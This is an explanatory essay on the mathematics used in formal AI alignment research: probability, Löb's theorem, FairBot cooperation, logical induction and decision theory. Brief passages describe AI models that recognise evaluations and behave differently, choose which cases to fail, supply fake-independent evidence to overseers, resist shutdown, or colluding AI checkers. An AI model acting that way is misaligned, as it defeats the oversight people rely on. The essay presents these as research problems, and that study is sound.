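# Mathematical preparation for theoretical and formal AI alignment research

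## What is this mathematics for, and what does all of it assume?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Most work on it is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure how it behaves, and make changes. A smaller group defines a mathematical model of an agent, a learning process, a neural network or a scheme for supervising AI, and tries to prove what must happen in that model.

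Developers can rarely write down what they want, so they train models on a stand-in. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, call this stand-in a proxy and describe the alignment problem as the gap between the proxy and the objective people care about. For example, a cow detector trained on photographs of cows in grassy fields may learn to detect grass instead, and so miss a cow standing on sand. Improving the model does not by itself close the gap. A strong coding model can write a program that passes every supplied test but fails on an untested input, and more capable models can exploit subtler gaps.

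### Why theorems and not only experiments

Experiments can test only existing systems, but much of this work is motivated by concern about later, more powerful ones. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers must align an AI before it can overpower them, and that the alignment must then hold once it can. Similarly, making a colleague mock dictator of a town whose residents can still overrule him is a poor test of how he would act with control of a country and its army. A mild version of this problem already exists. Some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), so a model may do well on a test partly because it recognised that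 it was being tested.

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues most directly for theory. There are no powerful agents to experiment on, and he thinks building one to find out would be too dangerous. He also thinks researchers lack understanding rather than data. His model is Alan Turing, who worked out what computers can and cannot do by reasoning about computation in general.

A long reply beneath Altair's essay objects that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that people remember the exceptions. Humans and present-day AI models are both partly agent-like, the reply continues, so a theory of agents with nothing to say about either gives little reason for trust. Computation may also have been unusually easy to formalise. This seems right as far as it goes: a proof secures the step from assumptions to conclusion, and leaves open whether the assumptions describe any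 real machine. But experiments face a version of the same trouble. *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that theorists and experimenters alike work on a substitute for the real problem and hope that the answer carries over. (Its author also notes that the early theoretical approach made slow progress and fell out of fashion.)

In practice, the more modest position is to combine theoretical guarantees with other kinds of evidence. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects such guarantees to be one part of the case that a system is safe. UK AISI's *Research Agenda* also warns against reading too much into them. Learning theory typically guarantees success in all but a small fraction of cases and treats the failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose which cases it fails on.

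### The main families of theoretical work

Agent foundations is the search for mathematical definitions of agency, reasoning and goals, including for agents that are part of the world they reason about. In his earlier *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair compares what he hopes for to Newton's *Principia* and the Church–Turing thesis, which made precise what it means to compute something. He wants to use proofs to understand how systems behave, and says he is not aiming for a provably safe AI.

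Learning theory studies how well a learner's success on examples it has seen carries over to new ones. This matters for alignment because, as UK AISI's *Learning Theory* explains, a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to build a whole theory of agents and alignment from learning theory.

Many functions can fit the same data, and the theory of neural networks studies which of them training produces. Interpretability theory studies how a network stores concepts in the numbers it computes. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to bring mathematicians into the field, Levine (2026) connects the two by arguing that networks fitting the same data equally well can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, so predicting that behaviour requires knowing what the network computes inside.

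Incentive analysis takes an agent's objective as given and works out what the agent has reason to do, such as gather resources or resist shutdown. Many of these researchers instead want corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let the people responsible correct it or switch it off.

Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it themselves. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* counts debate among the most promising candidate solutions. In a debate, two AI systems argue and a weaker judge checks only small steps of the argument.

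Researchers in provable safety try to prove guarantees about particular systems, often using a computer to check every step of the proof. The graduate course for the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, running in Toronto in autumn 2026, includes formal verification and robustness certificates under this heading. A robustness certificate is a proof that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer.

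These literatures are small. *Theory*, a page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists four to ten papers for each of nine lines of work. The literatures also draw on the same basic mathematics.

### Probability and information

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The expectation of a quantity is its average under that distribution: multiply its value at each outcome by the outcome's probability, then add. In symbols,

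$$\mathbb{E}[f] = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ and $\sum$ means "add over all outcomes".

Most training objectives are expectations, so a model can score well on average and still fail disastrously in rare situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe two driving models that show this. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one situation in a thousand is a hazard. Model A has a penalty of 1.0 on ordinary roads and 10 in hazards, while model B has 1.1 and 2. The expected penalties are about 1.009 for A and 1.101 for B, so a developer who minimises the average picks A, even though its penalty in hazards is five times as high. They propose replacing the single average with many separate requirements, each with its own situations and its own acceptable penalty, and minimising the probability that the system violates a randomly chosen requirement.

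Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)},$$

where the bar means "given". Imagine that 1% of models have a hidden fault, and that a test flags 90% of faulty models but also 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are faulty and the test flags 90 of them; it also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. A flagged model is therefore faulty with probability 90/585, or about 15%. A flag from a second test with the same error rates raises this to about 77%, provided the two tests err independently. If the second test merely repeats the first one's mistakes, the figure stays at 15%. UK AISI treats this as an open problem for oversight, since an AI could offer many pieces of evidence that look independent and share a source.

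Information theory starts from surprise. If an observer gave an outcome probability $p$, their surprise when it happens is $-\log_2 p$, measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads gives one bit of surprise, and less likely outcomes give more. Entropy is the expected surprise of an observer who knows the true distribution. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. In a town where it rains on 90% of days, whether it rains on a given day has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because the weather is mostly predictable.

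KL divergence measures how badly one distribution, $s$, approximates another, $r$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, s) = \sum_x r(x) \log_2 \frac{r(x)}{s(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average extra surprise that comes from believing $s$ when the truth is $r$. A forecaster who says "50% rain" every day in the rainy town has an average surprise of 1 bit, of which 0.47 is unavoidable and the other 0.53 is the divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric. Someone who expects 90% rain in a town where it rains half the time has an average extra surprise of about 0.74 bits. The most familiar application is in language models, which learn to predict the next word or word-fragment by lowering their average surprise at human text. Levine observes that because the entropy of that text is fixed, training a language model amounts to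 lowering a KL divergence.

### Networks, losses and eigenvalues

A vector is a list of numbers, which you can picture as an arrow. The inner product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so $(3,4)\cdot(4,-3) = 12 - 12 = 0$. A zero inner product means the arrows are perpendicular. If both arrows have length 1, an inner product near 1 means they point in almost the same direction. A neural network consists largely of inner products. Each unit takes the inner product of its input with a list of adjustable numbers, the weights, adds a constant, and applies a simple fixed function such as $\max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

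For theory it helps to treat the network as a function of its weights, with the data held fixed. Consider a tiny network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and output $f(x) = b\cdot\max(0, ax)$, which should return 2 when the input is 1. If the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is the squared error, then for positive $a$ it is $L(a,b) = (ab-2)^2$. At $a = b = 1$ the loss is 1, and its slope in each weight is $-2$. Gradient descent computes these slopes and takes a small step downhill. A step of 0.1 times the slope moves both weights to 1.2 and lowers the loss to about 0.31.

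Training could end at $(1,2)$, at $(2,1)$ or at any other positive pair whose product is 2, and all of these compute exactly the same function. Eigenvalues describe this kind of freedom. A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another by taking the inner product of each row with it. An eigenvector is a nonzero vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor. At $(1,2)$ the second derivatives of the loss, which record how sharply it curves, form the matrix

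$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It sends $(2,1)$ to $(20,10)$, so one eigenvalue is 10, and it sends $(1,-2)$ to $(0,0)$, so the other is 0. Adding a tenth of $(2,1)$ to the weights raises the loss from 0 to 0.27, while adding a tenth of $(1,-2)$ raises it to only 0.0004. Large networks have many such flat directions, and much of the theory of deep learning studies their consequences.

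### Choices over time

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts repeatedly. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. Consider a machine that can run slow or fast:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | Slow | 1 | Cool |
| Cool | Fast | 2 | Hot |
| Hot | Slow | 1 | Cool |
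| Hot | Fast | 2 | Hot or off, with probability 1/2 each |
| Off | None | 0 | Off |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. To compare policies, suppose each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The value $V$ of a state is then the reward now plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state. For the policy "fast when cool, slow when hot", this gives two equations, $V(\text{cool}) = 2 + 0.9\,V(\text{hot})$ and $V(\text{hot}) = 1 + 0.9\,V(\text{cool})$, which give a value of about 15.3 from the cool state. Always running slow has a value of 10, and always running fast has a value of about 5.3. The alternating policy is the best one available, and it never risks the off state. The table includes no reward for self-preservation, but the off state's lack of reward and exit is enough to make avoiding it optimal.

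Real agents seldom see the full state. In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives only noisy observations. It keeps a probability distribution over the states it might be in and can update this distribution with Bayes' rule.

### Three levels of preparation

How much more than this a person needs depends on whether they want to read a result, apply it, or prove new ones. A theorem from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua shows the difference. Take a trained system and a large population of requirements, of which the developers used some in training. For each requirement, square the amount by which the system's expected penalty exceeds the acceptable level. The theorem concerns the gap between the average of these squares over the whole population and the average over the training requirements. To estimate that gap to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to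 make

$$N = \frac{8 \ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

random draws of a requirement from each of the two groups, and to test the system on $1/\varepsilon$ fresh examples per draw, rounding both numbers up.

Reading this requires a first course in probability. The reader has to know that $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. The reader also has to see that a small gap is not reassuring on its own, because a system that fails equally everywhere has a gap of zero.

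With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires 3,506 draws from each group and ten examples per draw, or 70,120 examples in all. Halving the error multiplies the number of examples by roughly eight. Anyone applying the formula must also confirm that all penalties and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, that the draws are independent, and that nobody adjusts the system after seeing the results.

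Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua trace the need for so many examples to a bias in the measured squared excess, which a better theorem has to address. If the penalty on each example is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 and the threshold is exactly 1/2, the true excess is zero, but the squared excess measured with $k$ examples averages $1/(8k)$. Sampling more requirements does not remove this bias. They avoid it with a different estimator, which makes many rough assessments using few examples each and corrects them with a few assessments using many examples. The number of examples then grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^3$.

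The move from applying mathematics to proving things depends partly on mathematical maturity, which is the ability to read and write proofs, handle unfamiliar definitions and see which details matter, as distinct from knowing particular theorems. *Mathematical maturity*, a literature review from New Zealand, cites Steen's 1986 argument that the term is impossible to define, though he thought it involved abstraction and synthesis. Braun (2019), in *Precise Definitions of Mathematical Maturity*, calls the phrase vague and wants teachers to name specific abilities instead, including stating assumptions, testing conjectures on examples, recognising a rigorous argument and persisting when stuck. Naming them separately matters because people can have some of these abilities without others. Braun describes students who compute a derivative correctly but cannot use it to find a tangent line. The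 counterpart here would be someone who calculates 3,506 correctly, retrains the system after a bad score, tests it again on the same requirements, and does not notice that the guarantee no longer applies.

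## What logic, computability and decision theory does agent foundations use?

An agent that is part of the world may have to reason about itself, about programs that reason about it, or about a successor it is about to build. Each case involves self-reference, which logicians have studied since the 1930s. Much of the technical work in agent foundations applies a single result from that literature, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

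### Proofs as numbers

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A formal proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, such as the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". A computer can check such a proof mechanically. The notation $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$ means that the sentence $\varphi$ has a proof in PA.

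PA's sentences are only about numbers, so Kurt Gödel gave every symbol, sentence and proof a number. One simple code turns the list 3, 1, 2 into $2^3 \times 3^1 \times 5^2 = 600$. Every number factorises into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the list from 600. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation on numbers, and PA can express any calculation that a program can carry out. "Some number codes a proof of $\varphi$" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians write as $\Box\varphi$.

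It is easy to confuse $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$ with $\Box\varphi$. The first is a claim that people make about PA, while $\Box\varphi$ is a sentence inside PA, which PA may or may not prove. Three facts connect them, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies them as the conditions that, combined with self-reference, yield Löb's theorem:

- Necessitation: if $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$, then $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\varphi$.
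- Axiom K: $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box(\varphi \to \psi) \to (\Box\varphi \to \Box\psi)$.
- Axiom 4: $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$.

The list does not include $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, meaning "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true". People who trust PA believe this for every $\varphi$, but PA cannot prove it in general.

The self-reference comes from the diagonal lemma. For any formula $F(x)$ about a number $x$, there is a sentence $\psi$ that PA proves equivalent to $F(\ulcorner\psi\urcorner)$, where $\ulcorner\psi\urcorner$ is the code number of $\psi$. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the short construction in full. Let $e(n)$ be the code of the sentence you get by substituting $n$ into the formula with code $n$. Let $\beta(x)$ be the formula $F(e(x))$, let $b$ be its code, and let $\psi$ be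 $\beta(b)$. Then $\psi$ amounts to $F(e(b))$, and $e(b)$ is the code of $\beta(b)$, which is $\psi$.

### Löb's theorem

If $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$. The proof has eight steps:

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence $\psi$ with $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$.
2. Necessitation, applied to the left-to-right half, gives $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box(\psi \to (\Box\psi \to \varphi))$.
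3. Two uses of axiom K give $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$.
4. Axiom 4 gives $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$, so $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
5. By hypothesis $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$, so $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\psi \to \varphi$.
6. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1, so $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \psi$.
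7. Necessitation gives $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\psi$.
8. Steps 5 and 7 give $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. If $\varphi$ is $0 = 1$, then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove $0 = 1$.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Critch uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

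| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always earns one more point than cooperating, game theory predicts that both players defect in a single round. They get 1 point each, although both would get 2 if they cooperated. The prediction can fail if the players are programs that read each other's source code. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself achieves mutual cooperation with that copy, but it defects if the copy's code contains even one extra comment.

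Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot. What happens when two FairBots play each other is harder to see, since each one's move seems to depend on the other's. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and none initially gave a right answer for a valid reason.

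The two FairBots cooperate. Let $A$ be "the first cooperates with the second" and $B$ be "the second cooperates with the first". From the programs' code, PA proves $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would contain a proof of each, so PA also proves $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $A \wedge B$. The argument doesn't require the programs to be identical, so they can be in different programming languages. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reuses the argument in multi-agent learning to show that neither player gains by replacing its FairBot with something else.

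FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, though defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot fixes this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. It searches for this proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The stronger system is needed because proving that FairBot defects against a defector requires proving that FairBot's search fails, and PA alone cannot prove that PA never proves a falsehood.

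Barasz and colleagues analyse such programs in provability logic, which keeps only the rules for $\Box$ and ignores the details of arithmetic. A computer can then find the actions of two programs by solving a formula that refers to its own provability. This setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps impossibly long computations, so they do not conclude that intelligent agents in general will cooperate.

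### What happens when the search must stop

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's FairBot$_k$ tries only proofs of up to about $k$ symbols and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates. To show that two copies still cooperate, he had to track proof length at every step of the proof of Löb's theorem. Writing the number $k$ takes about $\log k$ symbols, joining two proofs takes the sum of their lengths plus a constant, and proving that a proof exists takes additional symbols. The total grows more slowly than $k$, so the argument works once $k$ is large enough.

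The theorem guarantees only that some search budget works, and how large it must be is unknown. Levine lists this as open problem MAIS-01: given a $k$-symbol proof of $\Box P \to P$, how many symbols can the shortest proof of $P$ require? With an explicit polynomial bound, a programmer would know what budget to allow.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts much of this subject into Lean, a proof assistant. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and statements. To trust the results, a reader has to inspect only ten definitions, because Lean checks the rest. One theorem shows that if a proof has length $n$, its existence can be proved in a length bounded by a polynomial of degree 16 in $n$. The high degree doesn't break Löb's argument, which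 applies the bound only to proofs far shorter than $k$. No one has yet computed a value for the cooperation threshold.

They also settled the open problem of what happens when CupodBot plays bounded FairBot, with an argument that needs very few technical tools. CupodBot defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, which makes it bounded FairBot with the two actions swapped. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

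Other match-ups remain undecided because a program sometimes has to prove that another program's search failed, and that proof may be longer than the search budget. The difficulty reduces to an open question in proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be. The question is whether the system can prove, in about $n$ symbols, that none of its own proofs of length up to $n$ derives a contradiction.

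The early papers treat cooperation as the aim, but Duclaux and colleagues treat it as a possible danger, since two AI systems that are supposed to check each other could cooperate against the people relying on them. In one simulation with eight programs, they varied how much a signal reduced each program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity. At one setting of the programs' caution, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of that uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The sharp threshold depends on an assumption about the undecided matches. These are toy programs, and nobody has shown that large language models behave similarly.

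### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in PA that the action is safe, and it is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule. Before switching the successor on, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will have a proof of "$a$ is safe" for any action $a$ it takes, so it needs to infer "$a$ is safe" from $\Box(a \text{ is safe})$. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only if it already proves that $a$ is safe. An agent that could make this inference for every action would therefore prove every action safe, including harmful ones.

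Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 work on tiling agents, which are agents that approve successors like themselves. An agent with stronger axioms can approve a successor that uses PA, but that successor cannot approve an equal, so each generation has to be weaker than the last. The obstacle also applies to self-modification. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers avoiding part of it by letting the agent rewrite only some of its code, where the new code can be used for reasoning but not for taking actions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds the same problem in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences.

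The obstacle rules out trust that depends on proving that everything provable is true. People trust colleagues and their own future judgement without such a strong guarantee, which suggests replacing proof with probability.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't handle uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements well. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of $1 + 1 = 2$. But someone who has not computed the digit would sensibly give it a probability of 10%.

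Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat such probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every sentence, while a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a strategy that buys and sells in response to the prices. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means consistent with what the theorem-prover has established so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it. (A program runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the input size, here the number of the day.)

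Many properties follow from this one condition. Suppose the price of a sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents on each swing and never having more than 40 cents at stake. The condition rules out such a trader, so every price must settle down. Similarly, if some efficient program can identify a pattern among mathematical truths, the prices must eventually reflect it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same researchers, lists twelve properties of good reasoning. They designed the method for two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and derived the rest.

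Setting the prices is circular because trades depend on prices, and the prices must be chosen to account for those trades. Take the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". It is true and worth buying at 49 cents, but false and worth selling at 50. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would work. The definition therefore requires their orders to vary continuously with the price, so there is some price at which they neither buy nor sell.

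Setting prices for many sentences so that traders cannot profit requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: any continuous map from a closed cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. A point in the cube is a list of prices, one for each sentence. The map raises the price of whatever traders buy and lowers the price of whatever they sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, traders can buy only at \$1 and sell only at \$0, so they cannot profit.

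Brouwer's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but not how to find it, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until one limits the profit on day $n$ to $2^{-n}$ dollars. This keeps the total profit over all days below a dollar. The search always finishes, so the method is computable. But it searches an enormous space blindly, against a growing collection of simulated traders. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

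Logical induction offers a partial way round the Löbian obstacle. Given that it will later assign a sentence a probability above 95%, a logical inductor eventually assigns that sentence a probability of at least about 95%. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the inductor's trust in its later beliefs is approximate and weakens near self-referential sentences. Logical induction does not yet solve the successor problem, since a logical inductor estimates probabilities and does not choose actions.

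Scott Garrabrant recommended that newcomers study fixed points, which have already appeared here in several forms. FairBot depends on another fixed-point result, Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own source code.

| Theorem | What it supplies | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal lemma | A sentence equivalent to a claim about its own code number | Löb's theorem |
| Kleene's recursion theorem | A program that can use its own source code | FairBot |
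| Modal fixed-point theorem | A solution to a formula about its own provability | Working out what two proof-based programs do |
| Brouwer's theorem | A point that a continuous map leaves in place | Prices in logical induction |

### Do capable agents maximise utility?

Decision theory usually models an agent as maximising expected utility, where utility is a number for how good each outcome is. The standard justification is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It has four axioms:

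- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, it prefers $L$ to $N$.
- Continuity: small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it assigned a utility to each outcome and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. To see why, suppose it prefers a holiday to a book and a book to nothing. Set the holiday's utility to 1 and nothing's to 0. By continuity, the agent finds some chance of the holiday exactly as good as the book. If that chance is 30%, the book's utility is 0.3. Independence lets us replace the book with this gamble wherever it appears, so a 50% chance of the book is as good as a 15% chance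 of the holiday. Every lottery over these outcomes reduces to some chance of the holiday, and the agent prefers the larger chance.

According to coherence arguments, an agent that violates the axioms will lose out. One example is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay \$1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with A and \$10. It pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It now has A and \$7, and is willing to begin again. Levine suggests that competition may select against agents with such weaknesses, and adds that reinforcement learning trains agents on an explicit numerical objective.

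Critics accept the theorem but dispute what it implies about real systems. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function if utility can depend on the whole course of events. One such function assigns 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else. Even a robot that twitches forever maximises a function of this kind. Knowing that an agent maximises utility therefore doesn't help us predict its behaviour unless we restrict what the utility can depend on.

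Elliott Thornley developed another objection in 2023, concerning completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a degree and a job, or between the degree and the same job with \$1 less pay, but isn't exactly indifferent either. It might swap the job for the degree and then the degree for the worse-paid job. But it can avoid this money pump, without having a utility function, by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Defenders reply that an agent following this rule through enough choices will come to act as though it had settled the missing comparisons. How often that happens depends on which choices the agent faces and how far ahead it plans.

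The critics seem right that the theorem alone does not show that capable AI will pursue a fixed goal in the world. The defenders have better evidence from training, where developers reward systems for getting things done and wasteful inconsistency reduces their reward. But even this does not determine which goal a system pursues because, as Levine notes, an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially in new settings.

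### What functional decision theory needs from logic

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences. Critch describes two bounded FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment. Neither printout can affect the other, so causal reasoning recommends printing "defect" and collecting 3 points instead of 2. But FairBot cannot prove that a program that prints "defect" will cooperate, so it is logically impossible to defect against FairBot while it cooperates.

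Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, treats a choice as the output of an algorithm. The agent chooses the output that would lead to the best result, accounting for its effects everywhere something runs or predicts that algorithm. In the FairBot case, the agent compares the outcome where both cooperate with the outcome where both defect, and cooperates.

This requires defining "what would happen if my algorithm returned something else". The algorithm's output is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it returns "defect" when it actually returns "cooperate" leads to a contradiction, just as supposing that 7 is even does, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

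A small example shows how this goes wrong. A program can take \$5 or \$10. It searches for a proof in PA of the sentence $S$, "if I take the \$5 I get 5, and if I take the \$10 I get 0". If it finds one it takes the \$5, and otherwise it takes the \$10. Suppose $S$ is provable. Then, given a long enough search, the program takes the \$5 and gets 5. It doesn't take the \$10, so the second half of $S$ is true because its condition is false. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves $\Box S \to S$ and therefore, by Löb's theorem, $S$. The program finds the proof and takes the \$5.

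*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) calls these spurious proofs. They are a problem for an agent that acts in line with a proof about its own action, while an agent prepared to defy such proofs faces a different puzzle, the troll bridge problem. Functional decision theory therefore depends on an account of logical counterfactuals, and none is yet generally accepted.

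### Doubts about relevance

Much of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI argued that developers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and that even a small mistake could be catastrophic in a very powerful system.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, published his doubts about agent foundations. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real one. His main examples of such descriptions were Solomonoff induction and AIXI, idealised theories of prediction and action that no computer can run exactly. He said few AI researchers advocated the work, and he thought training AI to reason as people do was more promising. He put the chance that mature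 work of this kind would significantly help at about 20%, or around 10% after allowing for other research.

In MIRI's favor, Dewey thought its decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, though few philosophers had taken it up, and he granted that basic science often reveals truths nobody could have predicted. Soares later described MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. On that view, a theorem can be useful without describing any system engineers will build. Löb's theorem is arguably an example, since it shows that a natural plan for safe self-improvement cannot work as stated.

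Nevertheless, the most capable AI systems today are large neural networks that owe little to these formalisms, as Dewey expected. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research and parted with its agent foundations team. The mathematics has since been applied to collusion between AI agents, a question that arises whether or not anyone designs those agents from axioms. The project by Duclaux and colleagues on this question had support from a funding programme of the UK's AI Security Institute.

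### How much logic to learn

Someone who can follow the eight steps of Löb's proof can read the FairBot paper. For a fuller understanding, it is enough to know basic computability (programs as data, and problems that no program can solve) and to have taken a first course in mathematical logic that reaches Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Barasz and colleagues recommend George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* and a short introduction by Per Lindström. *Logical Induction* also requires familiarity with limits, continuity and polynomial time, and patience with long definitions.

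Extending the results takes more specialised knowledge. Sharper bounds for FairBot require proof complexity, and new proof-based programs require the semantics of provability logic. Better logical inductors would need efficient algorithms to replace the blind search. Logical counterfactuals are harder to prepare for because they still lack a definition. As a first exercise for MAIS-01, Levine suggests writing a bounded proof search for two simple agents in a weak system and tabulating the smallest $k$ at which they cooperate. A good programmer with one logic course could attempt this.

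## What measure theory, convexity and learning theory does infra-Bayesianism require?

Logical inductors handle uncertainty about mathematics, but an agent also has to learn about the world it acts in. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is a theory of what an agent can guarantee when that world is too complicated for it to model. Classical learning theory is the place to start, because infra-Bayesianism relaxes one of its assumptions.

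### Learning from examples

A learner picks a rule from a set of candidates, called its hypothesis class. Suppose each rule accepts the numbers at or above some threshold and rejects the rest. The learner sees random numbers labelled by the true rule, and guesses that the threshold is the smallest accepted one. This guess is never too low. It wrongly rejects more than 10% of future numbers only if no example fell in the 10% of cases just above the true threshold. With $m$ independent examples, the probability of that is at most $0.9^m$, which is below 0.05 for $m = 29$. So 29 examples are enough for the guess to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which here means an error rate of at most 10% with probability at least 95%. The number of examples that a class requires is called its sample complexity.

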